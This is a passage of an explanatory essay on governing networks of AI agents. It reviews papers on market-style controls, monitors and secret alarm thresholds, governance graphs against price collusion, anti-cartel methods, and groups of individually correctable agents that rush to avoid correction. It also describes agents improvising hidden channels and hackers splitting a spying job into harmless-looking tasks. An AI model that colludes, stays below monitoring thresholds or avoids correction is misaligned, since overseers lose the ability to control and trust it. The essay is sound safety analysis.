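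Agents would also pay for the nuisance they cause. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for adding text to a shared database if 95% of it repeated what was already there, because this makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. An agent that added new, verifiable facts would pay little. Circuit breakers would react to sudden changes, such as a surge in transactions. They might start by raising the fees of a few overactive agents and, in an emergency, pause all nonessential activity.

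**Safety standards for each agent.** Each agent would have to resist manipulation, keep records that people can audit, and stop when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping an agent would also have to stop any work it had handed to other agents.

**Monitoring.** People and AI systems would watch for collusion, agents that accumulate too much power, and sudden gains in what a group of agents can do. Some alarm thresholds would be secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them. Independent overseers would have the authority to step in, and investigators would have tools to reconstruct what led to an accident.

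**Regulation.** When no single agent is responsible for a harm, the law could hold the group liable, as it holds a company liable for what its employees do together. Insurers could charge more for risky agents, or refuse to cover them and so keep them out of markets that require insurance. Other rules would limit how much computing power one group could control.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not yet ready. They also point out that a market is of little use if it can't affect the outside world, but every connection to that world can let harm escape. People could approve each consequential action, but a large group of agents could overwhelm them with requests. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones unless customers paid extra for a safety certificate.

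According to the paper, the layers will give robust protection if they mostly fail for different reasons. But several depend on the same register of identities. Without it, nobody would know whose deposit to take, which agent had earned a bad reputation or whom to sue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four layers fails 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. If a corrupted register disabled all four 1% of the time, they would fail together at least 100 times as often. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the related danger that powerful people or the agents themselves could take over the market's central machinery for their own use.

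"Distributional AGI Safety" also suggests that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions but can't see what goes on inside a model. This argument is only partly convincing. In the pricing experiments, a perfect record of prices wouldn't have shown why they stayed high. The rules also cover only what happens inside the market, so a circuit breaker on approved channels wouldn't have counted the messages on the board that OpenAI's agents improvised.

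### Institutional AI

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) respond to the DeepMind team's call for ways to put such controls into practice. They argue that training and written instructions aren't enough, partly because a model can learn a goal its developers didn't intend. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. A capable model may also treat safety rules as optional when they get in the way of its goal, and agents that behave well alone may gradually start to collude when they interact.

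The proposed remedy is a governance graph, a formal map of the rules. It defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence. Under such a graph, a seller might move from normal trading to a formal review, then to a suspension, and back to trading after a period of good conduct. The graph is meant to make obeying the rules the most profitable choice, even for an agent that doesn't care about them.

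A companion paper applies the graph to pricing agents in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Take two sellers without costs and a price equal to 12 minus the total output. If each looks only to its own profit, both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If they collude, both produce 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Each therefore gains 2 per round from colluding. With a fine *F*, a chance *d* of catching a colluding seller and a chance *f* of wrongly fining an honest one, collusion stops paying when

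(*d* − *f*) × *F* > 2

If the monitor catches collusion 25% of the time and never fines honest sellers, any fine above 8 deters collusion. If it wrongly fines honest sellers 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed 10. If it fines honest sellers as often as colluding ones, no fine is large enough, because colluding doesn't make a seller more likely to be fined.

The approach therefore depends on detection, which is hardest when sellers collude without communicating. But a market operator can impose the approach on agents from any developer without access to their parameters, which is an advantage over better training.

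### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Competition authorities have had to deal with the same problem among people. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort their methods into five groups and look for an equivalent of each among AI agents:

| Method | Example among people | Possible version for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | European truck makers paid €2.93 billion for a price cartel | Lower scores, loss of tools, exclusion from the market |
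| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing that cartel | Immunity for the first agent to report, rewards for agents that spot collusion |
| Monitoring and audits | Authorities screen bids for public contracts with statistical software | Complete logs, and random checks that replay past decisions |
| Market design | Sealed bids hide each offer from rivals | Agents can't see rivals' current moves, and newcomers keep joining |
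| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't grow too close to an industry | Operators rotate the overseeing models, and people keep an off-switch |

There is some evidence that sanctions work on simple programs. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and others in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error settled on high prices. The researchers then added a penalty for charging more than the market average, and as they raised it, collusion fell almost to zero. The penalty directly changed how these programs learned. A language model whose parameters stay fixed while it trades only receives the loss as information in its input, so it may react differently.

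Leniency may be harder to transfer, since it depends on a participant that knows it is colluding. A program can learn that high prices are profitable without representing a plot that it could confess. Banerjee's two-stage price-drop rule, which Idowu and colleagues also describe, avoids this problem. A regulator promises to make up the lost income of the first seller to cut a collusive price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Retaliation then no longer hurts the first seller, so each seller has a reason to cut before the rest. In theory, prices fall at once and the regulator never has to pay. But agents could abuse badly set rewards by colluding and then taking turns to report.

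Almost all of these methods are hard to apply because it is difficult to tell what caused the agents' behaviour and who is responsible for it. Investigators of a human cartel can look for the meeting or email in which people agreed. With AI agents, they would have to trace the behaviour to part of the training, and copies of one model may act alike without any agreement. Fining a company for conduct it neither programmed nor could have foreseen might be arbitrary, but if no company is fined, companies have little reason to prevent such conduct.

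Copying makes punishment harder still. A developer can replace an agent that has a bad record with a slightly altered copy that has a clean one, and nobody has settled how much an agent must change before it counts as new. If a new identity costs $50, a $1,000 fine won't deter an agent that can abandon its old one. The register that Tomašev and colleagues want would help by making the legal owner answerable for every copy. It would work in a market that requires registration, but not on the open internet.

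The methods can also undermine each other. Published records help expose corruption, but they also let colluding firms check that none of them is breaking the agreement. The European Commission therefore made container shipping companies stop announcing their price intentions. By the same reasoning, overseers should be able to read a log of what agents do, but competitors should not. Cutting off communication between agents makes it harder for them to collude, but it may also leave an agent with no way to report collusion.

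The evidence on variety, which matters most to Drexler's argument, is mixed. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which larger and more varied groups of language-model agents colluded less, but Lee found no significant average difference when sellers ran on different models. Variety probably helps in some markets, but buying from three suppliers may not be enough to prevent collusion.

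### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that agents that are each corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off, don't always form a corrigible group. Inspecting each agent on its own is therefore not enough to ensure that the group is safe, though it would be much easier than governing a network.

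Earlier work on a single agent had given a reason for optimism. Suppose that an agent isn't sure what its user wants, and that a certain action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of doing 10 worth of harm. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If an agent waits for its user, who will stop the action if it would do harm, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that wants what is best for its user will therefore wait and accept correction.

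Agrawal and colleagues find that agents which are corrigible one at a time can become incorrigible as a group, because each now has to consider what the others will do. A simple example, which isn't theirs, shows how this can happen. Two agents work for different users, and only one of them can take an opportunity like the one above. The payoffs to the first agent's user are:

| | The other agent waits | The other agent rushes |
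|---|---|---|
| This agent waits | 3 (an even chance of 6) | 0 |
| This agent rushes | 2 | 1 (an even chance of 2) |

Each agent does better by matching the other, since waiting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other waits, and rushing yields 1 rather than 0 if the other rushes. An agent that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to rush will rush too, and if both rush, neither user gets a chance to intervene. Each agent would have accepted correction if it had been alone, and both users would have been better off if both agents had waited. More training in obedience might not help, because each agent is already doing the best it can for its user. A rule that made both wait would help, but only someone with authority over both could enforce it.

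A group can also do harm when no member has a reason to refuse its own task. Anderson cites a spying campaign, disclosed in 2025, in which hackers had AI agents divide the operation into harmless-looking parts and carry them out.

One of Drexler's conditions is that each system gets only the information its task requires. This makes it harder for the systems to collude, but it also makes this kind of misuse easier, because it hides the purpose of the job from a system that might otherwise have refused. Somebody therefore has to see the whole job. In Drexler's design, separate monitoring systems do this and report to the people in charge, which protects those people from their AI systems. It wouldn't have protected the victims of the spying campaign, because the hackers were the people in charge. In such cases the overseer has to be independent of the user. The company that runs the model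 is an obvious candidate, but only if it can tell that the separate requests belong to one job.
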